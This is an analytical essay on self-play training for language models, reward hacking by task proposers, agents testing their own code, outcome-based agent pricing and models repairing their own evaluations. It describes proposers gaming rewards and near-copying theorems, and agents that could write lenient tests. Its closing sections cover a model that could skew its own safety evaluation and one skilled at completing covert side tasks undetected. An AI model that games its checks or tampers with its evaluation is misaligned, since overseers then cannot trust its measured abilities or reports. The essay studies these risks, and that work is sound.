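Programs have learned games by playing against themselves since Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Both players in checkers have the same role and follow fixed rules. Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play, in which the two roles differ, in 2017, when they had one agent set goals for another in navigation and control tasks. OpenAI applied the method to robotic manipulation in 2021. According to *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's goal-setting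 agent earned its reward when the other agent failed.

Language model developers like this method because good problems are expensive to write, and a fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves. A proposer can keep supplying tasks of the right difficulty.

### Four systems from 2025

Most language-model versions repeat these steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The solver attempts each task several times, often eight or ten.
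3. A program checks the answers. Where no program can, the solver's most common answer counts as correct.
4. The training algorithm makes the solver's successful attempts more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write tasks like those that earned the most.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes tasks built from short Python programs, their inputs and their outputs, and the solver has to work out the missing part: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits some examples. Python checks the answer, as in the SKATE contest. Although it trained only on these programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter version of the model improved its average mathematics score by 10.9 points.

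*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which a program can't check in the same way. The proposer and solver start as two copies of one model and train in turns. The solver answers each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose by about seven points.

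Chen and colleagues gave their proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and also treated the most common answer as correct. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. But a comparison run that rewarded format reached 55% on linear equations, so the model may have learned more about presenting answers than about algebra.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to open-ended instructions, which have no single correct answer. A separate model scores each reply. *LongZero* (2026) reports that other researchers had extended training on self-written tasks to games and agents by October 2026.

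### What the proposer earns

The simplest reward for writing a question is the solver's failure rate, 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions with a search tool, uses this formula. On its own, it gives the highest reward for a question the solver never gets right, whether the question is hard, is impossible or has a wrong answer key.

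Kuba and colleagues similarly rewarded their proposer with the negative of the solver's average score. After 1,000 rounds of training, the proposer generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank with 12 litres of air. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. In some experiments, the exchange eventually turned into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense".

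The solver was partly responsible, because with one scoring model it learned to answer most requests in Python, regardless of their content. The researchers then had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for the clarity of the request and the usefulness of the reply, and added this rating to both roles' rewards. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the final scores hardly differed. The trained model's replies beat the original model's 40.6% of the time with the added rating and 40.1% without it, compared with 40.9% after training on an existing set of instructions.

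Other systems give no reward for a task that is too hard. The table compares four rewards when the solver makes ten attempts. For the first two, the columns show how many answers are correct. The last two have no answer key, so the columns show how many answers match the most common one, and the count is never zero.

| Proposer's reward | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
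| Failure rate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R-Zero | – | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's rule is the failure rate with one change: a task that the solver never completes earns nothing. *More* (2026) still used this rule in October 2026, with eight attempts per task. If the solver's true chance of success on each attempt is *q*, the proposer's expected reward is

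(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸.

The proposer's average reward is zero for an impossible task and highest, at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. A proposer therefore gains nothing from an unsolvable puzzle, such as reversing a good hash function. But it could write a program that hashes a number, divides the result by four and prints the remainder, which Python would run to give a definite answer. The solver, unable to calculate the hash without running code, would guess correctly a quarter of the time, and the proposer would earn close to the maximum reward for a task that teaches the solver nothing. A system would have to ban such programs separately.

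A more direct approach is to reward problems for measured improvement in the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a system called SOAR that trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests the copy on a separate reference set, then discards it. If the copy's accuracy rises from 40% to 43%, every problem in the group gets a reward of 0.03. A group of useless problems should get roughly no reward, however hard they are, but a useless problem in a useful group gets the same reward as the others.

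Measuring improvement is also slow. When the CompassPlay researchers rebuilt SOAR, each step took 16 separate training runs and produced at most four different rewards for 256 problems. Twenty steps would have taken a single GPU 109 hours. The solver's average coding score ended lower than it started, but this is weak evidence against the original SOAR because the researchers ran their version only once and had to change the method in five ways.

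### When disagreement counts as difficulty

R-Zero's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The formula pays for disagreement, which can come from a hard question or from a bad one.

Suppose the proposer asks how many ways four people can sit around a table. The answer is 24 if the seats are numbered and 6 if only the order around the table matters. If the solver gives each answer half the time, *p* is 0.5 and the question earns the full reward of 1. A clear question that the solver answers correctly 80% of the time earns only 0.4.

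The next step widens the gap, because R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues say that this filter also improves quality, since very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question. The filter would remove a question that produced ten different answers, but it would also remove the clear question, which had eight matching answers, and keep the ambiguous seating question. The solver would then train on whichever reading of the seating question got the most votes, and would learn no mathematics from it.

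The paper supports its formula with an earlier result that a solver's potential to learn from a task is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's chance of earning a reward. This expression is highest when *p* is 0.5. When the reward depends on a vote, the same mathematics describes how far training could move the solver, possibly towards a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues' programming tasks have a similar weakness. The proposer writes five tests along with each task, and earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. If one test is wrong, a correct program fails it and passes the other four, so the proposer earns the full reward because of its own mistake. The solver scores 0.8, and training may then favour a program that passes the faulty test.

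R-Zero's labels became less accurate with each round. Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed were correct. The labels were right 79% of the time after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, accuracy was lower and fell faster. The researchers also tried a version in which one model both set and solved the problems.

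| After round | Correct labels, two models | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score, two models | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 | 43.9 |

The questions also became harder, so falling accuracy doesn't prove that the proposer had learned to write ambiguous ones. The first-round solver answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. A vote among the solver's answers will be wrong more often on harder questions, even if every question is sound. The two judges were also 14 points apart by the third round, so at least one of them made many mistakes or had trouble with the questions.

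The single model that both wrote and solved the problems did worse at every stage. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself, which would be a form of self-bias. Absolute Zero also used one model for both roles and still improved, probably because Python checked the answers.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why the mathematics scores eventually fell either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were. The researchers suspect that training a model on its own output also makes that output less varied. Other researchers have continued to use the formula, including in *Learning What to Practice* (September 2026), which adopts it for its own proposer along with R-Zero's penalty for repetition.

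### The same problem many times

If a proposer finds a type of question that earns a high reward, training encourages it to keep writing that type. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within a batch, so it can miss a problem that is repeated in different words or in a later batch.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured how much the range of R-Zero's questions narrowed. Mishra used a language model to sort about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning, then assigned each new question to the nearest group. The model's questions covered 89 groups before R-Zero's self-play training and 65 after it. The share of questions in the ten largest groups rose from 61.2% to 79.5%, and one group had 951 questions, almost 50 times the average.

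Nearly all of those 951 were about when one polynomial is divisible by another. Three of Mishra's examples require finding the smallest *n* such that 1 + *x* + … + *x*ⁿ is divisible by a given polynomial, and the same short method solves all three. Another requires finding the smallest positive *n* such that *x*ⁿ + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1, but no such *n* exists. A solver that misses this may give several different numbers, and R-Zero's formula could reward the proposer for the disagreement.

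Mishra's own system, Prism, multiplies a reward for difficulty by a bonus for neglected topics:

*g*(*p*) × (1 + 5*r*).

*r* is close to 1 for a group that the proposer has rarely visited and close to 0 for one it has visited often, and the system keeps its record of visits from round to round. The difficulty term *g* peaks when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and is zero below 50% or above 90%. Before the bonus, a question that splits the answers evenly earns 0.375 and one with 80% agreement earns 0.875. R-Zero's reward ranks these two questions in the opposite order. But the bonus can multiply a reward by almost six, so an ambiguous question on a rare topic can earn more than a clear one on a common topic.

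Prism's questions covered 107 groups, partly because the system rewarded the proposer for covering the same groups that Mishra then used to measure coverage. The narrowing under R-Zero is more informative, since R-Zero's reward doesn't refer to those groups. Prism also scored higher than R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by 1.4 points on one of the main ones. Mishra says he reran R-Zero under the same conditions, but all seven of its scores match those in the original R-Zero paper to two decimal places, so the comparison may mix results from different set-ups.

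### Self-Guided Self-Play

A proposer can also write problems that are varied and have answers a program can check, but that still don't help the solver. Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), using much longer training runs than earlier work. They trained a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

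Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

- The Solver makes eight attempts to prove each of the chosen theorems and each new problem.
- The Conjecturer is the proposer. For each theorem that the Solver hasn't yet proved, it writes a related problem that should be simpler.
- The Guide compares the new problem with the unproved theorem and scores its quality.

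The Conjecturer's reward is a product, *D* × *G*, so a problem has to do well on both parts. The difficulty reward *D* is zero if the Solver never proves the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − *s*. The Guide's score is

*G* = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem includes assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

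For example, suppose the Solver proves a problem in two of its eight attempts, and the Guide rates the problem's relevance 4, its complexity 1 and its redundancy 0. The difficulty reward is 0.75 and the Guide's score is 6, so the total reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A problem that the Solver proves only once has a higher difficulty reward, 0.875, but if its conclusion joins several unrelated alternatives, the Guide's score is zero and so is the total reward.

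The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, without any new problems. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove, and the estimate for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7% higher. After 8 million attempts, the Solver had also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved. This result exaggerates the difference, because it counts only theorems that ordinary training had failed to prove, and ordinary training had made only 4 million attempts.

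After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved with four attempts at each. This is a striking result for the method, but the small model had practiced on these theorems at length, while the larger one was only given a short test. The small model had made about 1,900 attempts per theorem, counting its attempts at the new problems.

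The researchers then removed the Guide and rewarded the Conjecturer for difficulty alone. Over 80% of its problems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A proof of "A or B or C" has to establish only one of the three, so some of the difficulty may have come from finding the easiest part. The Conjecturer produced far more problems suitable for training than it had with the Guide, but the Solver proved fewer of the original theorems.

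Bailey and colleagues describe this as the Conjecturer "hacking" its reward. The Conjecturer learned this behaviour because training reinforced whatever kept the Solver's success rate low but above zero. Lean checked every proof, so wrong answers can't explain the result.

The Guide modestly improved the final result, raising the estimated ceiling from 65.5% to 67.1%. The researchers advise caution about differences of less than about 1.1%. Even without the Guide, the method did clearly better than ordinary training. Showing the Conjecturer an unproved theorem seems to have mattered more than the Guide. When the researchers removed both, the new problems brought no improvement over ordinary training.

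They also tried leaving the Conjecturer untrained so it couldn't learn to exploit a reward. This did better than ordinary training but worse than a trained Conjecturer with no Guide, even though the trained one had learned to exploit its reward. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problems that an unchanging Conjecturer could write.

The Guide's scoring rules also depended on people. The researchers looked for flaws in the problems from a long trial run and instructed the Guide to mark them down. The rule that gives zero to long either-or conclusions targets the fault that appeared without the Guide. A longer run could produce a fault that the rules don't cover, and the Guide might keep rewarding it because the Guide doesn't learn. There was no sign of this in the experiment, where the problems stayed close to the original theorems in length and form. The researchers still expect harder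 theorems to need a Guide that learns.

The Solver's training method matters too. When the Solver was trained with a widely used type of algorithm, its answers became so uniform that it either proved a given problem nearly every time or failed nearly every time. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the new problems gave no advantage over ordinary training.

### Better answers and outside material

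Proof checkers can also remove wrong answers from programming tasks. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a proposer writes a formal specification, which states mathematically what a program must do. A solver then writes the program and a proof. A checker accepts them only if the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas unit tests try only a few.

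The researchers give their proposer no reward. They label existing problems as easy, medium, hard or impossible for the current solver, show the proposer some of them, and ask it for a new problem at a chosen level. The solver trained this way, starting from one collection of problems, had a success rate of 25.3% on a different collection, compared with 11.0% after training on the starting collection alone.

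A checker can verify an answer without showing that the question was worth asking. In the paper's example, the specification for a sorting program requires the final list to be in order, a condition that a program could meet by replacing every number with zero. A complete specification must also say that the list keeps its original contents. The system checks that each specification is logically valid, but a valid specification can still leave out something its author meant to include, or describe a program that nobody needs.

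Most subjects have no proof checker, so some researchers give the proposer outside material instead. SPICE, a system Mishra describes, has the model write questions about passages from retrieved documents. The passages introduce topics and facts the model might not have produced itself, and should make repetition less likely. But the proposer can still ask about a trivial detail or word a question badly. In Mishra's comparison, SPICE had the best score on one of seven mathematics benchmarks, the 2025 AIME competition, and trailed Prism on the other six.

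*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which builds on R-Zero. According to Mishra, R-Few shows the proposer a few examples that people wrote and labelled. He says these examples delay the point at which improvement stops, but also bias the proposer towards the topics people chose. In his table, using 5% of the available examples rather than 1% made little difference. With 5%, R-Few beat R-Zero on four benchmarks and lost on three. R-Few's scores came from its own paper, so small differences may not mean much.

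Another approach, used in *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026), combines an R-Zero-style reward with an extra reward for disagreement between three solvers. Two are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a Llama model from Meta. The extra reward is 0 if all three settle on the same answer, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all three differ. It counts for half as much as the R-Zero-style reward.

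The new reward can identify questions that look easy only because one model is confidently wrong. But it doesn't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones, so a question with three defensible readings could earn the maximum reward. The solver's average was 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's on competition mathematics and 0.60 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The researchers trained their proposer for one more round than R-Zero's, which could explain some of the gain. They tested only that one round, so it isn't known whether the new reward would prevent a later decline.

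### Rewarding problems that help with others

CompassPlay, from September 2026, estimates whether a problem is useful without SOAR's repeated training runs. For any problem with a known solution, a computer can calculate the gradient, which describes how a small training step on that problem would change the model's internal numbers. CompassPlay rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between the gradient for a new problem and the gradient for a set of reference problems. The reward is 1 if training on the new problem and training on the reference problems would change the model in the same direction, 0 if the changes are unrelated, and negative if learning one would tend to make the model worse at the other.

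The researchers tested this on Absolute Zero's programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The proposer never saw those 32 problems. A task still qualified only if the solver sometimes completed it and sometimes failed. The hashing task might meet that condition, but it would earn little reward unless learning its answer also happened to help with the mathematics.

| Proposer's reward | Average coding score | Average mathematics score |
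|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward improved coding by about two points but did not improve mathematics. CompassPlay improved both. However, its mathematics scores varied by several points between runs, and the version without a proposer reward ran only once. Calculating the gradients also takes time, so a full CompassPlay run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by about one point in coding and by less than that in mathematics.

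A second experiment used the theorems from the Self-Guided Self-Play study. This time the proposer started from a theorem the solver had already proved, and the reference was the solver's proof of that theorem. The proposer could therefore see the problem that would determine its reward. It learned to return the theorem with few changes, often only to the names. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies.

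The researchers reduced the reward for problems that resembled the original, and the copying almost disappeared. With this change, CompassPlay matched the difficulty reward's final result using 40% fewer GPU-hours, but its own final total was only slightly higher, at 2,031 theorems proved compared with 2,010, in one run each. Comparing wording can catch a renamed theorem but may miss a copy restated in a different form. Hiding the reference problems, as in the programming experiment, prevents direct copying. Someone still has to choose those problems, and that choice determines what the proposer learns to treat as useful.

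## Agents that set the tests or targets for their own work

A company that uses an agent needs a way to decide whether to accept or pay for its work. For code, one way is a unit test, which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expects. Coding agents often write both the code and its tests, then report that every test passes. The agent has then set the standard for its own work, because the program that runs the tests applies whatever rule the agent wrote.

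### Code and tests with the same mistake

Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the days from one date to another, including both dates. An agent that overlooks "including both dates" writes code that returns 4 for Monday to Friday, and a test that expects 4. The test passes, although the right answer is 5. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this can happen without any pressure to score well, because the code and the test come from the same misreading.

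Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They had five models write solutions to three sets of Python tasks. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The model then wrote tests for that program, either continuing a conversation in which the faulty code appeared as its own answer or starting a new session with only the task description. A set of tests caught the fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

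Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The researchers also tried showing the model both the description and the code in a new session. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, from the share of faults caught using the description alone.

| Model | Code shown in a new session | Code earlier in the conversation |
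|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The two columns are similar, so the harm seems to come from reading the code. If the models had been protecting their own work, the drop should have been clearly larger in the conversation where the code appeared as their own.

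Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their tests didn't help. With the checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but caught fewer faults. Tests written from the description alone caught more faults than tests written with the code in view, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. The share of the code's lines that the tests ran didn't explain the difference either. The most likely explanation is that models that had seen the code expected the wrong answers. Even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than a full description with the code attached.

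Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to expose, and they did not count it as a catch when a test rejected a faulty program because the test's expected answer was wrong. Their figures therefore don't show that 86% of wrong programs pass their authors' tests. On faults this hard, though, a pass is weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose a fifth of an agent's programs are wrong, and every correct program passes. If the tests stop 14% of the wrong ones, about 18% of the programs that pass are still wrong. If the tests stop 25%, the figure is 16%. The tests would have to stop 80% of the wrong programs to bring it down to 5%.

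Other studies also found that wrong expected answers are common. *TestPrism* (2026) had two experts sort 286 failed attempts at writing tests. Half failed because a check was wrong, about 35% because the tests missed relevant behaviour, and the rest because the tests didn't run properly. In *REAgent* (2026), which covers bugs in existing software, only 13% of the tests that models wrote without special guidance were correct. The paper's method raised this to between 23% and 46%.

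### Separating the tester from the coder

A second agent can write the tests instead, but according to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, this reduces shared mistakes only if the second agent doesn't adopt the first one's interpretation by reading its code, reasoning or tests. Two agents running on the same model may still misread a task in the same way. In the Python experiment, when new sessions of the same model wrote tests without seeing the code, the tests caught 25% of the faults instead of 14%.

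Changing the model probably helps too, but different models also share faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) looks at 34 partly correct programs for one problem. They failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Two small models had written half of the programs.

Mistakes shared by an agent's code and tests matter more when the agent uses those tests to choose between solutions. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a coding model and a testing model against each other, describes a common method in which a model writes several solutions and its own tests, then keeps the solution that passes the most tests. If six of ten date functions wrongly leave out the last day and the tests contain the same mistake, this method discards the four correct functions.

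Imperfect tests can still be useful. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one model to write both code and tests, using the coder's wrong solutions to show the tester typical mistakes. Using the trained model's tests as the reward for training the original model then produced gains competitive with those from tests known to be correct. Training can average out the noise from random test errors over many tasks, but not a misreading that the coder and the tester share.

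Agents also write tests for reasons other than deciding whether their work is finished. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen and Peng (2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agents' test files contained many more statements that print values than statements that check a condition, which suggests that the agents mostly used the tests to see what the code was doing. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files but solved nearly as many problems as the best model.

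Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Terminator2 runs on, reports that a prompt asking the model to write tests first raised its score on the same benchmark from 80.8% to 81.4%. The prompt also asked for more tool use and more thorough reasoning, so the tests may have contributed little to this small gain.

SWE-bench comes with its own tests, so an agent can't raise its score there by writing lenient ones. A user who has no other tests and accepts code because it passes the agent's tests doesn't have that protection. None of these studies gave an agent a reason to write lenient tests. An agent rewarded for passing its own tests would have one, and could deliberately write weak tests in addition to making its usual unintentional mistakes.

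### Payment for each resolved conversation

Some companies now charge for an agent's work by the result. The software company Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses, and charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. Under Intercom's current terms, that price applies to both a "confirmed resolution", in which the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and an "assumed resolution", in which the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

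Intercom wrote this definition, so the vendor holds the authoring power here, while Fin only does the work. The exact rules matter to the buyer's bill:

| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| A frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
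| The customer comes back to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |
| An employee joins after Fin's answer, but the customer hasn't asked for more help | Yes |
| Fin hands over to a person because of an instruction in a "Procedure", a set of steps the buyer configures | Yes |
| Fin hands over because of an escalation rule for the buyer's whole workspace | No |

The last two rows show that buyers also have some control over what they are charged for. The customer may have the same experience in both cases, but whether the buyer pays depends on where it wrote the instruction.

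There is a good case for counting a customer's silence as success, because people who have found what they needed often close the window without thanking the agent. A vendor paid only when customers said thanks would go unpaid for much of its work. But people who give up also close the window. If a fifth of the conversations Intercom charges for ended with the problem unsolved, each solved problem cost the buyer about $1.24 rather than $0.99.

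The definition also affects which replies earn money. Suppose Fin isn't sure what a customer means. If the customer leaves after its reply, Intercom charges $0.99 for a guess but nothing for a clarifying question. An agent trained to maximise charges would learn to guess. There is no evidence that Intercom trains Fin this way, and buyers who keep finding unsolved problems can cancel.

Intercom's terms leave some charges unclear. Under one passage, Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person "at any point". But under another, it counts a conversation as resolved and charges for it if the customer asks for a person, Fin requests more information, and the customer stops replying.

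Intercom itself has misdescribed the rule, telling an event audience that it wouldn't charge if an employee replied after Fin. It does charge, unless the person Fin was helping has asked for further help. The company acknowledged the mistake in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its community forum in which a customer objected to the way Fin assumes success.

An earlier version of Intercom's definition already counted a customer's silence as a "soft resolution". Intercom has since started charging for other kinds of success, including some handovers to people. It charges $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising sales prospect and books a call or starts a trial. Intercom says in a post that its definition of success expanded as Fin took on more kinds of work, and reports an average resolution rate of 67% across its customers. Because a resolution can be assumed, that rate doesn't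 show how many people had their problem solved.

Intercom's reports on Fin list assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately, so a buyer can see how much of its bill comes from customers who stopped replying. The buyer could then ask a random sample of those customers whether Fin had helped them.

### Getting an honest target

An agent or its vendor might set its own target, such as the number of problems it will solve in a month. If it earns a bonus for beating that target, it has a reason to set it too low. Soviet factory managers had a similar reason to understate what they could produce, because doing so got them a lower target. A reform that began in 1971 tried to change this, and *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) worked out its effects.

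Under the reform, planners proposed a baseline target *b*, and the factory then chose its own target *t*. Its bonus rose by β for each unit by which *t* exceeded the baseline. If the factory produced more than its target, the bonus rose by α for each extra unit, and if it produced less, the bonus fell by γ for each missing unit. Leaving out the fixed amount for meeting the baseline, a factory that produced *y* received

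β(*t* − *b*) + α(*y* − *t*) if it met its target, and

β(*t* − *b*) − γ(*t* − *y*) if it fell short.

The scheme requires α to be the smallest of the three and γ the largest. Suppose they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the baseline is 80, and the factory knows it can produce 100:

| Target chosen | From raising the target | From missing or beating it | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 90 | 5 | +2 | 7 |
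| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 15 | −8 | 7 |
| 120 | 20 | −16 | 4 |

The factory does best by naming its true capacity. For each unit it aims too low, it gives up 0.5 for the higher target and gets back 0.2 for the extra output, a net loss of 0.3. For each unit it aims too high, it gains 0.5 for the higher target but loses 0.8 for missing it, which is also a net loss of 0.3.

A factory that isn't sure how much it can produce has to weigh the two mistakes. Raising the target by one unit always adds β. It costs α if output turns out to be above the target and γ if output turns out to be below. The factory should therefore keep raising its target until the chance of meeting it falls to

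(γ − β)/(γ − α).

With these numbers the chance is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the best target is the level the factory is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the planners raise γ to 1.1, the best target is one the factory expects to meet two times out of three. The scheme works like a proper scoring rule, except that it rewards an honest estimate of a quantity instead of an honest probability.

Weitzman's result depends on everyone agreeing about what a unit is. He assumed that the factory's mix of products was fixed. Suppose the scheme pays a support agent for resolved conversations. Each month the agent can solve 100 customers' problems, and another 50 customers leave without a helpful answer. If the agent also writes the definition and counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying, it can promise 150 resolutions, deliver 150 and earn 0.5 × 70 = 35 instead of 10. Its target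 is an honest forecast of the count, but the count no longer measures solved problems. A coding agent with a target for passing tests could do the same by splitting one easy test into ten. The bonus formula can correct a target set at a false level, but not a slanted definition, because the definition determines the numbers that go into the formula.

The scheme also weakens if this year's target becomes next year's baseline. A factory that names its true capacity of 100 earns 10 in the first year. Its baseline then rises to 100, so it earns nothing for producing 100 again. If it names 80 in the first year and produces 100, it earns 4, keeps its baseline of 80, and earns 10 by naming 100 in the second year. It therefore earns 14 over the two years by understating its capacity, compared with 10 by naming it truthfully.

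A smaller adjustment to the baseline discourages honesty less. If the baseline rises by only a fraction *k* of the gap between the old baseline and the target, raising the first target by one unit gains the factory 0.3 now and costs it 0.5*k* next year. Over two years, the factory earns more by setting an honest target as long as *k* is below 0.6. Over a longer period this limit is lower, because a raised baseline keeps costing the factory money.

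The Soviet planners meant to fix the baselines and coefficients for five years at a time, which Weitzman thought would greatly reduce this problem but not remove it. He left the problem out of his mathematics because he considered it too messy. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a reply to Weitzman's paper, Snowberger (1977) began to analyse it with a two-period version of the model.

Whether an AI agent would hold back for this reason depends on what its reward covers. If training rewards it for one task at a time, it gains nothing from a low baseline next month. The company selling the agent would gain from one, because it will negotiate the next contract.

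### A model that repairs its own evaluation

AI developers test a new model before releasing it, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. Coding agents are good at fixing the complicated software that runs these tests. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that, short of time, it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use such work to influence how its abilities are measured. It added that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

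Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It said that the model's training was unlikely to give it dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because if the model had tampered with the tests, they might not have revealed those goals. The first reason doesn't have this problem, but it is a judgment about training methods in general rather than a finding about this model.

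A model could also distort the results without any hidden goal. When it looks for the causes of its failures, it may find tasks where a faulty grader rejected a correct answer, and fix those tasks. If nobody checks its successes as carefully, tasks where the grader accepted a wrong answer stay as they are, and the score rises. Human engineers can make the same mistake. To measure the effect, a developer could have people, or a model from another company, repair a second copy of the evaluation, then compare the scores from the two copies.

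Some of the evidence about Opus 4.6 came from people rather than from this software. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher if it scored below certain benchmark levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully do that job. The model couldn't have changed their answers by editing code, but they were judging their own employer's product.

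Outsiders disagreed about how reassuring the company's account was. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but doubted several of the supporting claims. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

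Anthropic still did most of its testing itself in September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Outside testers also contributed to its decisions. The card includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, the part on whether the model behaves as intended. The review may catch errors, but the model's approval adds little assurance, because a model with a flaw that the assessment missed could also approve the assessment.

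Trusting a model with its own evaluation has also become harder to justify since Opus 4.6. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. When it monitored the model in actual use, it found no long-term deception or deliberate underperformance. These findings don't show that the model interfered with any test, but they make the general argument from training methods less reassuring.

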